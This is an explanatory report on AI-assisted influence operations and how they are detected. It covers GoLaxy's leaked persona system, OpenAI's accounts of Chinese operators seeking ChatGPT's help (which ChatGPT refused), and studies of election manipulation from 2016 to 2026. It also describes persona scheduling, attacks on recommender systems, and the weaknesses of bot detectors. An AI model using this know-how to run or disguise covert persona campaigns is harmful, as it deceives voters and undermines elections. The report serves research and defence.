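The fourth link distinguishes a swarm from a large number of persuasive chatbots, and researchers could test it ethically. They could recruit people to a private forum, tell them that some members may be AI agents, and vary how many agents take one side while keeping the arguments the same. They would then ask participants what most members believe and, a few weeks later, whether their own views had changed. Telling people in advance would probably weaken the effect, but a clear effect despite the warning would be strong evidence for the link.

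The last row follows the October 2026 paper on Mali and Ethiopia, in which Schroeder and colleagues say there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They also define a swarm in terms that investigators can check more easily, as several agents with lasting roles or identities that coordinate, adapt and divide tasks among themselves. This definition excludes a network of fake personas run from one centre and a propagandist who uses a chatbot to write posts.

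The researchers expect mixed operations to come first. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and judgement, while language models would translate, vary the messages and maintain the personas. Small models that run on ordinary hardware can already cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in a persona's voice, though nobody has tested them in a coordinated real-world campaign.

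## GoLaxy's system for profiling and influence

GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing, was promoting a system of fake personas before ChatGPT existed. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, founded the company. In an undated pitch to the academy's leaders, GoLaxy's team described the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which would find critics of China on foreign social media, help write replies to them, and post the replies through fake accounts. The pitch treats Hong Kong's national security law of June 2020 as recent, so it probably predates ChatGPT by about two years.

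The pitch is part of a 399-page leak. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to the files, and he examined them with Brett Benson, a political scientist there. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) made the leak public that August and attributed it to an employee apparently unhappy about pay and working conditions. Vanderbilt has since put the files online as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*. The files include pitches, software designs, work plans and a sales sheet for 2020, which divides a target of 42 million yuan for security customers among five salespeople, three of whom the company had yet to hire.

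GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had not built a bot network or psychological profiling tools, had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections, and was not affiliated with any government body. The last claim is hard to believe, because the company's chairman is also deputy director of the state institute it grew out of. Former American officials told the newspaper that US spy agencies had confirmed GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. After the newspaper contacted GoLaxy, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website.

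### The stages of the system

One research proposal in the files describes a loop in which a human operator assesses public opinion, finds targets, steers them and evaluates the effect. The other files describe each stage in more detail.

GoLaxy claims in its pitch that it gathers material from 8 million sources, including news media, social networks and messaging apps. A progress note records about 32 million Twitter accounts and 246 million posts.

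According to the same note, the team wanted to profile 200,000 of Hong Kong's roughly 750,000 Twitter users and had found over 170,000 accounts that might belong to Hong Kong users. Each profile would contain account details and the person's sex, age, occupation, location and education. These personal details are ordinary demographic facts, although the pitch claims an early ability to build psychological portraits of groups. In the British chatbot trials, using similar data made messages only about 5% more persuasive.

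**Mapping networks.** According to the note, there are about 9.5 million records of relationships between Twitter users, or roughly three for every ten accounts, whereas the average user in Facebook's voting experiment had 149 friends. GoLaxy could hardly have worked out who influences whom from so little data. It concentrated on prominent people instead, and claims to have identified more than 3,000 participants and 100 opinion leaders in two political controversies.

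**Writing content.** The software could continue a sentence, suggest source material, or turn one draft into several versions with the same meaning.

**Running personas.** The team said it had several hundred humanlike bots on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. A slide deck describes giving each persona a nationality, time zone, interests and political leanings. Under scheduling rules from November 2020, several bots could post the same message at once, but each then had to wait ten minutes before its next task. This capped each bot at 144 posts a day, or about 43,000 for 300 bots. Likes and follows had to be hours apart, partly because the team had too few internet addresses, so even in 2020 it was short of usable accounts and connections rather than text.

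**Adjusting.** The research proposal suggests rehearsing campaigns on a simulated society of many agents, similar to the simulated populations described earlier. It also proposes attacking the recommendation software of social platforms. The operator would create fake users whose recorded tastes resemble those of many real people, so that the software recommends to those people whatever the fake users appear to like. This could give an outsider some influence over a feed it doesn't control, but the document only sets out research goals.

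### Claims, work and effects

| Stage | Claimed or planned | Evidence of work done |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts | 8 million sources | Database counts and a report on a week of Taiwanese media |
| Profiling people | Psychological portraits | Profiles of Taiwanese and American politicians, and work on Hong Kong users |
| Mapping networks | Finding the people behind political events | Relationship records and data on Taiwanese parties and their leaders |
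| Writing content | Material fitted to the audience's habits and tastes | Descriptions of writing tools, but no sample conversations |
| Running personas | Several hundred bots, and later at least 100 multilingual personas | Scheduling rules and four accounts that outsiders traced to the company |
| Adjusting | Evaluation of effects and simulated rehearsals | No reported results |

There are no reported measurements of the system's effects on the public. GoLaxy claims in its pitch that GoPro had produced "certain political effects in relevant state departments", but read literally, this describes an effect on the company's government customers. The sales language resembles Cambridge Analytica's, and one of GoLaxy's proposals presents that company's supposed influence on the Brexit vote as fact.

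The evidence of data collection is much stronger. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan*, the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found 170 detailed files on politicians and about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, or roughly one record for every person in Taiwan. The presence of records from closed databases conflicts with GoLaxy's statement that its products rely mainly on open data.

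The New York Times reported that GoLaxy had profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, while Doublethink Lab described data on all members of the 117th Congress, which had more than 500. One of them probably misread the number. A specification from March 2024 suggests that such profiles were for a dashboard for following the US presidential election. Its pages on politicians drew partly on Wikidata, a public database, and partly on the politicians' public statements. The dashboard would help an analyst in Beijing follow the campaign, but the specification isn't a plan to persuade American voters. Former officials told the Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

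There is less evidence of actual campaigns. On Hong Kong, GoLaxy gives figures in its pitch for the people it identified and says it quickly countered their arguments, but it doesn't say how many posts or replies there were. A report on Taiwan dated 1 December 2023 analyses 634,448 posts and interactions from the previous week. It recommends mobilising a "cyber army" against the ruling party's claim that its main rival was selling Taiwan out to China. This shows that GoLaxy gave campaign advice shortly before an election, but not that anyone followed it.

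The New York Times reports that during the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies. The campaign doesn't seem to have made much difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to change course.

### First accounts and later readings

Goldstein and Benson gave the strongest interpretation in an August 2025 essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*. They wrote that AI-driven propaganda was "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated". In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*, Benson added that the old limits of cost, scale and labour "no longer apply". The Record described an "AI persona army" powered by DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

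The essay acknowledges that the documents contain no specific examples of the personas' conversations. DeepSeek's role is also doubtful, because most of the dated files come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, while DeepSeek-R1, the model the essay names, came out in January 2025. The evidence that GoLaxy used DeepSeek comes from GoLaxy's public website, so these accounts combined an old pitch for GoPro with a newer product. The New York Times was more careful, noting that the documents didn't make clear whether GoPro had ever generated and distributed targeted propaganda automatically.

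Doublethink Lab, in an analysis published in March 2026, takes GoLaxy's intentions just as seriously. The Online Citizen reports that the company's clients included a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. GoLaxy planned to sort people in Taiwanese news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and neutral ones, with at least 1,000 key people in each group. But the company had trouble creating convincing personas in large numbers without platforms noticing, and Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four accounts to it. GoLaxy engineers named in the files had followed or befriended two of those accounts.

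*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a German Marshall Fund report, places GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion. Most of the industry's customers are domestic, such as local governments, courts and hospitals that fear online criticism. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists the Communist Party's internet offices in Tibet and Qinghai as GoLaxy customers. Ohlberg finds that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing, and that human operators do much of the work. Companies like GoLaxy can't censor foreign platforms as the authorities censor domestic ones, and have to make each persona behave like a person with one device and a fixed time zone. This makes the accounts harder to detect but more expensive to run.

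The later readings fit the documents better. The system was short of funding, internet addresses and convincing accounts, so cost and labour clearly still limited it. However, language models have improved enormously since most of the files were written, so GoLaxy's problems then are a poor guide to what it can do in 2026. The four accounts are also a minimum, because investigators would miss any with no visible link to the company. Benson and Goldstein (2026) still maintain in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that the files show GoLaxy manipulating people through adaptable AI personas.

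### An operation described in ChatGPT's logs

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a related operation based on a different kind of evidence, a user's requests to ChatGPT. OpenAI linked the account to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The ideas included sending complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

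OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several platforms, attached to memes accusing Takaichi of links to the far right. Hardly anyone had seen them. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and no YouTube video had more than four. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The user also edited reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. By its own count, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western and other foreign platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

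OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure of such operations. This is partly right, because many of the tactics were meant to silence particular critics rather than persuade the public. Operators claimed to have insulted the dissident Hui Bo until he argued back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm why. The user also reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up. In Aldermere, the feed silenced Tom by showing his posts to hecklers. An operator who doesn't control the feed can send the hecklers directly, along with false complaints and threats, and doesn't need any success with the public.

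The user said the programme used AI models to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and keep records. But it still employed hundreds of people, and neither it nor GoLaxy's documented system meets Schroeder and colleagues' definition of an AI swarm, which requires agents to work with little human supervision. However, the staffing figures don't show how much of the work could be automated, because some of it took place offline, such as putting up hostile posters near the homes of critics' relatives, and a police department may have little reason to cut staff.

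A case from June 2026 is closer to GoLaxy's business. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts probably run by a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The company's staff posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity on several platforms, and planned believable personas of ordinary people for Facebook. Most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no engagement.

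### What a developer can and cannot see

An AI developer can see an operator's requests before anything is published, including plans that were never carried out and internal reports that platforms would not normally see. It can also match its model's output to public posts. In another case in the February report, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Because the same model wrote all the tweets from the same prompt, the difference in reach probably had more to do with the accounts than with the writing. This is useful evidence about delivery, but views don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

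Logs don't show whether what a user writes is true. An official reporting to superiors may exaggerate, as a company does in a sales pitch. OpenAI says it can neither prove nor disprove all of the user's claims, because some concern offline activity and checking others would require platforms' data. Its account is strongest where investigators matched a rare hashtag or a fake obituary in the logs to something they found online. Outsiders can check those public posts but not the conversations, and OpenAI decides which cases to publish. OpenAI also had a direct interest in its June report, because a second campaign it described was probably linked to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

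Developers can also miss operations that use other companies' models. The user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. When people run the models this way, the developers receive no record of what they type. The posts about Takaichi that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. OpenAI learned of the campaign because the user had asked ChatGPT for help with the plan and the paperwork.

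## Three elections in which investigators looked for manipulation

Hardly anyone saw the memes about Takaichi that OpenAI traced, but one failed campaign is weak evidence of what covert influence can do in a major election. Investigators have looked closely at three elections. They had survey answers linked to people's Twitter feeds for the United States in 2016, intelligence documents and payment records for Romania in 2024, and mostly counts of posts, accounts and views for the US midterms of November 2026. Only the 2016 data allow even a rough estimate of an effect on votes.

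### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined how many of the agency's posts could have reached ordinary users and whether those users changed their minds. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The participants also shared their Twitter account names. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts, covering eight months, from everyone the participants followed and searched them for accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian. They could therefore tell which posts might have appeared in a participant's feed, but not which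 ones the participant read.

In the last month of the campaign, the average participant could have seen about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The typical participant could have seen none, because 10% of participants accounted for 98% of the exposures. The 1% of users mentioned earlier, who accounted for 70% of exposures, were about 15 people in this sample. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

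People with more exposure did not move towards Trump more than others did. Using a model, the researchers estimate that his vote among participants changed by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They compare this with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they wrongly call his closest win; he won Michigan by about 0.2 points. Wisconsin is still a sensible comparison, because Hillary Clinton's easiest route to victory required Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Wisconsin had the largest Trump margin of the three.

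The interval also describes only Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If 0.78% of them had switched from Clinton to Trump, the national gap would have moved by about 0.3 points, since each switch changes the gap by two votes. That is less than the Wisconsin margin, though the shift in Wisconsin could have been larger if the effect was concentrated in a few states or spread to people who didn't use Twitter.

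The study is therefore decent evidence against a decisive effect through Twitter, but it can't exclude a modest one. On 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, it could rule out only associations larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The 2023 experiment on X's feed moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, an effect this study could easily have missed. Exposure also wasn't randomly assigned, and the estimates depend heavily on those few very exposed people. The study doesn't cover the alleged hacking of Trump's opponents or Facebook, where up to 126 million users could have seen Russian content over two years.

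Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Doubts about whether the 2016 result was legitimate lasted for years, and the researchers think these doubts may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

### The TikTok campaign in Romania

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been below 10% in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no campaign spending.

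Ten days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified summaries from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of these had been created in 2016 and had done very little before those two weeks. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 within a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Influencers had also accepted money to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters then supplied Georgescu's name. The summaries compared the campaign with Russian operations in neighbouring countries and suggested that a state was involved, but they gave no proof that Russia had organised or paid for it.

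Two of the payments were traced to Romanians. The $381,000 came from Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman whom prosecutors detained in 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for the influencers' campaign. The party had its own candidate and denied that it had meant to help Georgescu. If the denial is true, either someone else deliberately used the party's campaign to help him, or commenters did so without any plan. Romanian prosecutors still maintained in September 2025 that Russia had interfered in the election.

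Even the claim about the 25,000 accounts is disputed. In February 2026 Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published extracts from TikTok's submissions to the European Commission, in which the company said it had found no evidence of such a network working for Georgescu. TikTok had separately reported removing fake accounts that promoted him. The company had an interest in denying that it had missed a huge operation, and the committee was campaigning against European regulation of American platforms. But the intelligence services never published the data that would settle the dispute.

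### Annulling an election without counting changed votes

Romania's Constitutional Court ordered a recount, then confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. On 6 December, two days before the run-off and after voting abroad had begun, it annulled the whole election.

The court relied on an article of Romania's constitution that makes it responsible for seeing that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. This power is broader than the one in the election law, which lets the court annul a presidential vote because of fraud that could change who wins or who reaches the run-off. The court therefore asked whether the contest had been free and fair, and did not try to work out how many people had voted differently. It held that Georgescu's promotion had evaded the rules on campaign finance and labelling, and that the misuse of platforms' algorithms had given him an unfair advantage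 and misled voters. Similarly, sports officials can disqualify a runner for doping without having to prove that she would have lost without the drug.

The best defence of this approach is that ballots are secret, so a court that had to identify the changed votes could never act against covert campaigning, however serious. The contest for second place was also close, with about 2,700 votes deciding which candidate would face Georgescu in the run-off.

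Critics included Elena Lasconi, the candidate who had won that place, and later the US vice-president, JD Vance, who thought the intelligence was flimsy. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published general guidance in January 2025 without judging the Romanian facts. It accepted that courts may annul elections over online campaigning, but only in exceptional cases. It said they must set out the violations and evidence precisely and not rely on classified intelligence alone. By that standard the court's reasoning was thin. Its ruling shows that the judges thought the rules had been broken, but it is not evidence of how many votes TikTok changed.

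The repeat election in May 2025 roughly indicates how much of Georgescu's support was real. The authorities had barred him, but George Simion, another far-right candidate, won about 41% in the first round, even with TikTok under close scrutiny, before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Many Romanians evidently wanted a far-right candidate, though anger at the annulment may have increased Simion's vote.

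In December 2024, the European Commission opened a case against TikTok that was still unresolved in early 2026. It concerns whether the company properly assessed and limited the risks to elections from its recommendation software, coordinated accounts and paid political content. The Commission could fine TikTok without showing that anyone had changed their vote.

### AI-made advertisements in 2026

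The most visible use of AI in the 2026 midterms was in ordinary political advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that researchers had found at least 164 advertisements made or altered with AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the count was close to 300 and the spending over $187 million by the last weekend before the vote. The Wesleyan project had identified less than $50,000 in spending on such advertisements for the whole 2024 cycle.

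The project looked for AI labels, press reports and signs in the images themselves, so it probably missed some AI-generated advertisements. Its totals include both realistic fakes of well-known politicians and advertisements in which AI only improved the visuals, according to Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). By October only 27% of the tracked advertisements carried an AI label, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). One labelled advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, with cards reading "Celebrate 9/11".

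IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that Republican sponsors paid for 88% of this advertising. The Democrats won in a landslide, and the winners included El-Sayed and James Talarico in Texas, whom another AI-made advertisement had shown defacing a Bible. Their victories don't prove that the advertisements failed, because both men might have won by more without them. Measuring the advertisements' effect would require a holdout group of voters who weren't shown them, as in the earlier field tests of political advertising.

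### Where the Russian videos found their viewers

Researchers use the name Storm-1516 for a Russian operation that stages fake videos with actors and spreads them through popular accounts. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes the first two days of a false accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. A month-old X account with few followers posted two videos, and 15 accounts that a researcher identified as bots immediately shared them. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then posted it in replies to politicians and journalists. One of the two videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By the end of the second day, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts.

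The bots gave the video some early activity, but the large accounts could bring it an audience. The Internet Research Agency had also depended on other people's followers, since by election day in 2016 retweets accounted for 75% to 80% of exposures to foreign influence accounts. In Romania, the operation relied on paid influencers' audiences to spread its message.

View counts are a poor measure of that audience because bots can inflate them. Bloomberg analysed 130 videos and fake newspaper pages from another Russian operation, Matryoshka. One video had 155,300 views but only two likes and no reposts, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*. Some counts reached as many as 200,000 within an hour and then stopped, whereas interest from real people usually fades gradually. The material concerned 29 of the 36 races for governor, but Deschide.md's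 *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin* reports that most of it attracted little attention. Some of the 857,000 views of the Storm-1516 video could also have come from bots.

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found similar weakness in three China-linked groups of accounts on X. CNA reports that most of the attention these accounts received came from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a third Russian operation, produced more than 150,000 posts on X aimed at American, Israeli and French elections, and used over 1,000 bots to promote them. The report doesn't estimate how many people read the posts.

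These campaigns may have aims other than changing minds. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked them for years, told KPBS that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but that an operation can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, who founded the research company Alethea, thinks the final posts before an election are meant to stir up anger or fear and so affect turnout. A study that measured only whether voters switched sides would miss these effects, although Eady's team did include people who stayed at home or chose a third party in one of its measures.

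Some accounts that look like influence operations may have no political aim. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated presenters praising Trump, and several of the presenters used the same words and faces. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that nobody knows who ran the accounts. TikTok called them spammers chasing engagement. Each post cost an estimated $1 to $3, so a political operation and spam are both plausible, and viewers would get the same false impression either way.

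### One in nine posts

The broadest count in 2026 came from Cyabra, a company that sells tools for finding fake accounts. Its report *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* (2026) says that all six races it analysed had coordinated inauthentic activity, in which accounts act together while hiding that they are run together. The activity was concentrated in the replies to candidates.

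UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) summarises The New York Times' account of Cyabra's findings. Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts on four platforms between 31 August and 19 October. It classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated and estimated that one in nine posts about the races was inauthentic. But on X, real users drew 99.8% of views. If one in nine posts on X was also inauthentic, the average real post there had about 60 times as many views as the average fake one.

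The fake accounts could still have influenced people who read the replies. In the race for governor of Georgia, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts Cyabra considered inauthentic during periods that included debate week, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). If a quarter of replies are fake and all take the same side, that side appears to have 62.5% support even when real users are evenly divided. In Georgia the fake accounts attacked both candidates, so some of the distortion would have cancelled out. Nobody has shown that the replies gave readers a false idea of what other people thought or changed how they voted, and the researchers don't know who ran the accounts.

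Cyabra has a commercial interest in finding fake accounts, and no one seems to have published an independent check of its 2026 classifications. WSB-TV reports signs of coordination for only hundreds of accounts in Georgia, so the larger total isn't evidence of a single organised group. The total may also include many real accounts wrongly classified as fake.

Cyabra's earlier estimates have the same problem. In 2022 it put fake profiles on Twitter at 13.7%, while Twitter said that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam. Those figures could both be right, since many fake profiles may rarely be active, though Twitter also had reasons to prefer a low number. In 2024 Cyabra reported that 15% of the accounts praising Trump and criticising Joe Biden were fake. But *Fake US election-related accounts proliferating on X, study says*, in The Straits Times, gives counts of 12,391 out of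 94,363, which is 13%. The difference is small, but outsiders would need the underlying list of accounts to find out what Cyabra had counted.

### Is attention the limit?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study misinformation and persuasion, made the general case for scepticism in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argue that there was already far more false content online than anyone would read, and that the people who consume most of it usually go looking for it. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give people more time to read it or make them want more of it. Better fakes also add little if crude ones already satisfy the people who want to believe them.

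The exposure figures largely support this. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the average participant's feed included posts from Russian accounts, politicians and national news media, and under 3% of these posts came from the Russian accounts. Posting ten times as much wouldn't have increased exposure tenfold, because ordinary users would still have had to retweet the posts. In 2026 the operations could produce almost unlimited material, but most of it still had few readers.

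But an operator can buy or borrow attention, as the payments in Romania and the large accounts in the Storm-1516 case show. The limit also hardly applies to a company that runs a feed or a popular AI assistant, since it already has its users' attention. The sceptics' argument applies best to outsiders who flood a platform with posts, the kind of operation investigators find most often.

The main reply is that investigators know only about the operations that failed or were clumsy. Researchers catch accounts that post at the same second or reuse the same sentences, so a careful operation would be missing from their figures. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may come to light much later, and that people who were targeted have an incentive to keep quiet.

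The point about biased samples is right, but it doesn't show that successful operations exist. The Internet Research Agency is a useful test, because Twitter published its lists of the agency's accounts only after the election. Many of them operated throughout the campaign without users knowing what they were, yet they reached few people who were open to persuasion. An operation that reached a large audience through public posts would also attract journalists and researchers, though perhaps too late to matter. But private messages and chatbot conversations can reach many people without leaving public posts for Graphika or Cyabra to count.

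## Why detection is hard and what evidence would settle it

An investigator who suspects mass manipulation has to find out whether anyone is running an operation and whether it changed what people believe or do. These questions need different evidence. A police raid on a room full of phones could prove that an operation existed, but neither the raid nor a count of fake accounts would show whether it changed any votes. If a good survey found that support for selling Aldermere's waterworks had risen by three points, the investigator would still need evidence that an operation caused the rise.

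### Clues in the text, the account and the network

Software for recognising AI writing looks for statistical patterns in word choice, and a short post may not contain enough of them. In research cited by He and colleagues, human readers told AI text from human text correctly only 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describe a network of automated Twitter accounts that was found because some of them accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT used to refuse forbidden requests with a stock phrase identifying itself as an AI language model. A search for that phrase found 9,112 accounts, but when the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, they judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Searching for even such a distinctive phrase therefore turned up mostly innocent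 users.

The connections between accounts were more revealing. Some of the suspicious accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which led the researchers to 1,140 accounts that promoted cryptocurrency and used stolen selfies. On average, each followed about 13 of the others. Any two of them were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase. The AI-text detectors available in 2023 could not distinguish these accounts' posts from human ones. But the researchers found the network only because its operators had made a mistake, so we can learn little from this case about operators who don't.

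*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested existing detection methods on a set of accounts already known to be either human or AI-run. It combined the posts of 1,907 people from six news forums on Reddit with those of 1,000 accounts that GPT-4o mini ran in a simulated copy of the forums.

| What the method uses | Accounts classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (call every account human) | 66% |
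| Text of posts | 51% |
| Account data, such as how often it posts | 71% to 78% |
| Replies between accounts, with text and account data | 73% to 90% |

The method that used only the text did worse than labeling everyone human, although it had scored 96% on a collection of bots from 2015. The network methods did best, but the simulation may have helped them. Its human posts came from an archive, so no person could reply to a bot. Detectors would not have that clue on a real forum.

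Using language models to detect bots has not solved the problem either. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) reports tests of Llama and Mistral models on three older bot datasets. The models missed between 38% and 54% of the bots, and between 26% and 42% of the accounts they flagged were human. Newer models might do better.

### What similarity can reveal

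Network methods rely on the fact that independent people rarely make the same unusual choice. If one user in 1,000 shares a certain obscure article, the chance that two particular strangers both share it is one in a million. When two accounts repeatedly share the same obscure articles, they almost certainly have something in common, which may be an operator or just a newsletter they both read.

Accounts that post a lot will match more often by accident, so researchers adjust for volume. If two accounts have *n*₁ and *n*₂ posts and *c* pairs of matching posts, one common score is

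*similarity* = *c* / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

Two accounts with 100 posts each and 20 matches score 0.2. Two news outlets with 2,000 posts each and 20 matches score only 0.01.

A search for identical text easily finds a campaign that copies its posts, but it finds nothing if a language model words every post differently. Software can compare meanings instead, but people who react independently to the same news also say similar things, so the campaign stands out less from ordinary posts.

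In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested five kinds of detector on Telegram data in which they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign. They collected 1.07 million real messages from 195 public channels covering the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts, then added invented AI-written campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to a copy of the data.

Searching for identical text worked perfectly on campaigns that copied the same wording across channels, but did no better than chance when each channel had its own wording. Comparing meaning instead found every campaign that pushed its message often, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When set to catch 80% of a campaign's channels, this method wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels.

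Quieter campaigns with vaguer messages were much harder to find. The researchers generated each campaign three times and looked at the ten most suspicious channels each time. For one quiet design, 3 of these 30 channels belonged to the campaign, and for another only 1 did. To catch 80% of the harder campaign's channels, the method also had to flag 16.6% of the genuine channels. With ten campaign channels among 195 genuine ones, that would mean 8 correct flags and about 32 wrong ones.

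The wrong flags also fell unevenly across groups. In that hardest case, the method flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A method that compared words rather than meanings flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels (five of eight) during the June 2025 war. Some of these groups are small, but a platform that acted on such flags would punish some political communities more than others for relaying the same sources.

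Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram where a language model played the genuine channels, and every detection method failed there. The simulated channels' posts were about 40 times as similar to one another as those of real channels, so the whole population looked like one campaign. Posts on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with AI. In one pair of simulations, the detector wrongly flagged 11 of the 15 genuine channels that had picked up the campaign's message, compared with just over half of all genuine channels. The sample is small, but it suggests that people persuaded by a campaign can come to look like its members.

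Other signals come from an account's behavior rather than its wording. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) represents an account's history as a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply. The version that works best for finding campaigns splits the string into sessions at every long pause and measures how much each session differs from the one before. Genuine users tend to change moderately from session to session, while accounts in the same campaign tend to change in similar ways.

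On 32 campaigns that Twitter had already identified, this method caught 88% of the campaign accounts, and 89% of the accounts it flagged belonged to a campaign. A search for accounts that reposted the same things caught 71%, and only 43% of the accounts it flagged belonged to a campaign. However, the method could learn from other accounts in the same campaign, which is easier than detecting a new campaign. On the cryptocurrency network, it did slightly worse than the search for shared reposts, so no single signal works best everywhere.

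Genuine movements are a harder problem because their members often act together. Union members may all post the same slogan on the morning of a strike. Di Marco and colleagues note that memes and a shared identity can also synchronise people who never agreed on a plan. They describe the accounts in their British election data only as coordinated, because they couldn't tell from the data whether the accounts were authentic. To distinguish a residents' group in Aldermere from personas run for the water company, an investigator would need evidence of who controls or pays for the accounts, such as shared devices or bank transfers.

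### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if fake accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts. It would flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so about 92% of the flagged accounts would be genuine.

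| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,000 | 900 |
| Genuine | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

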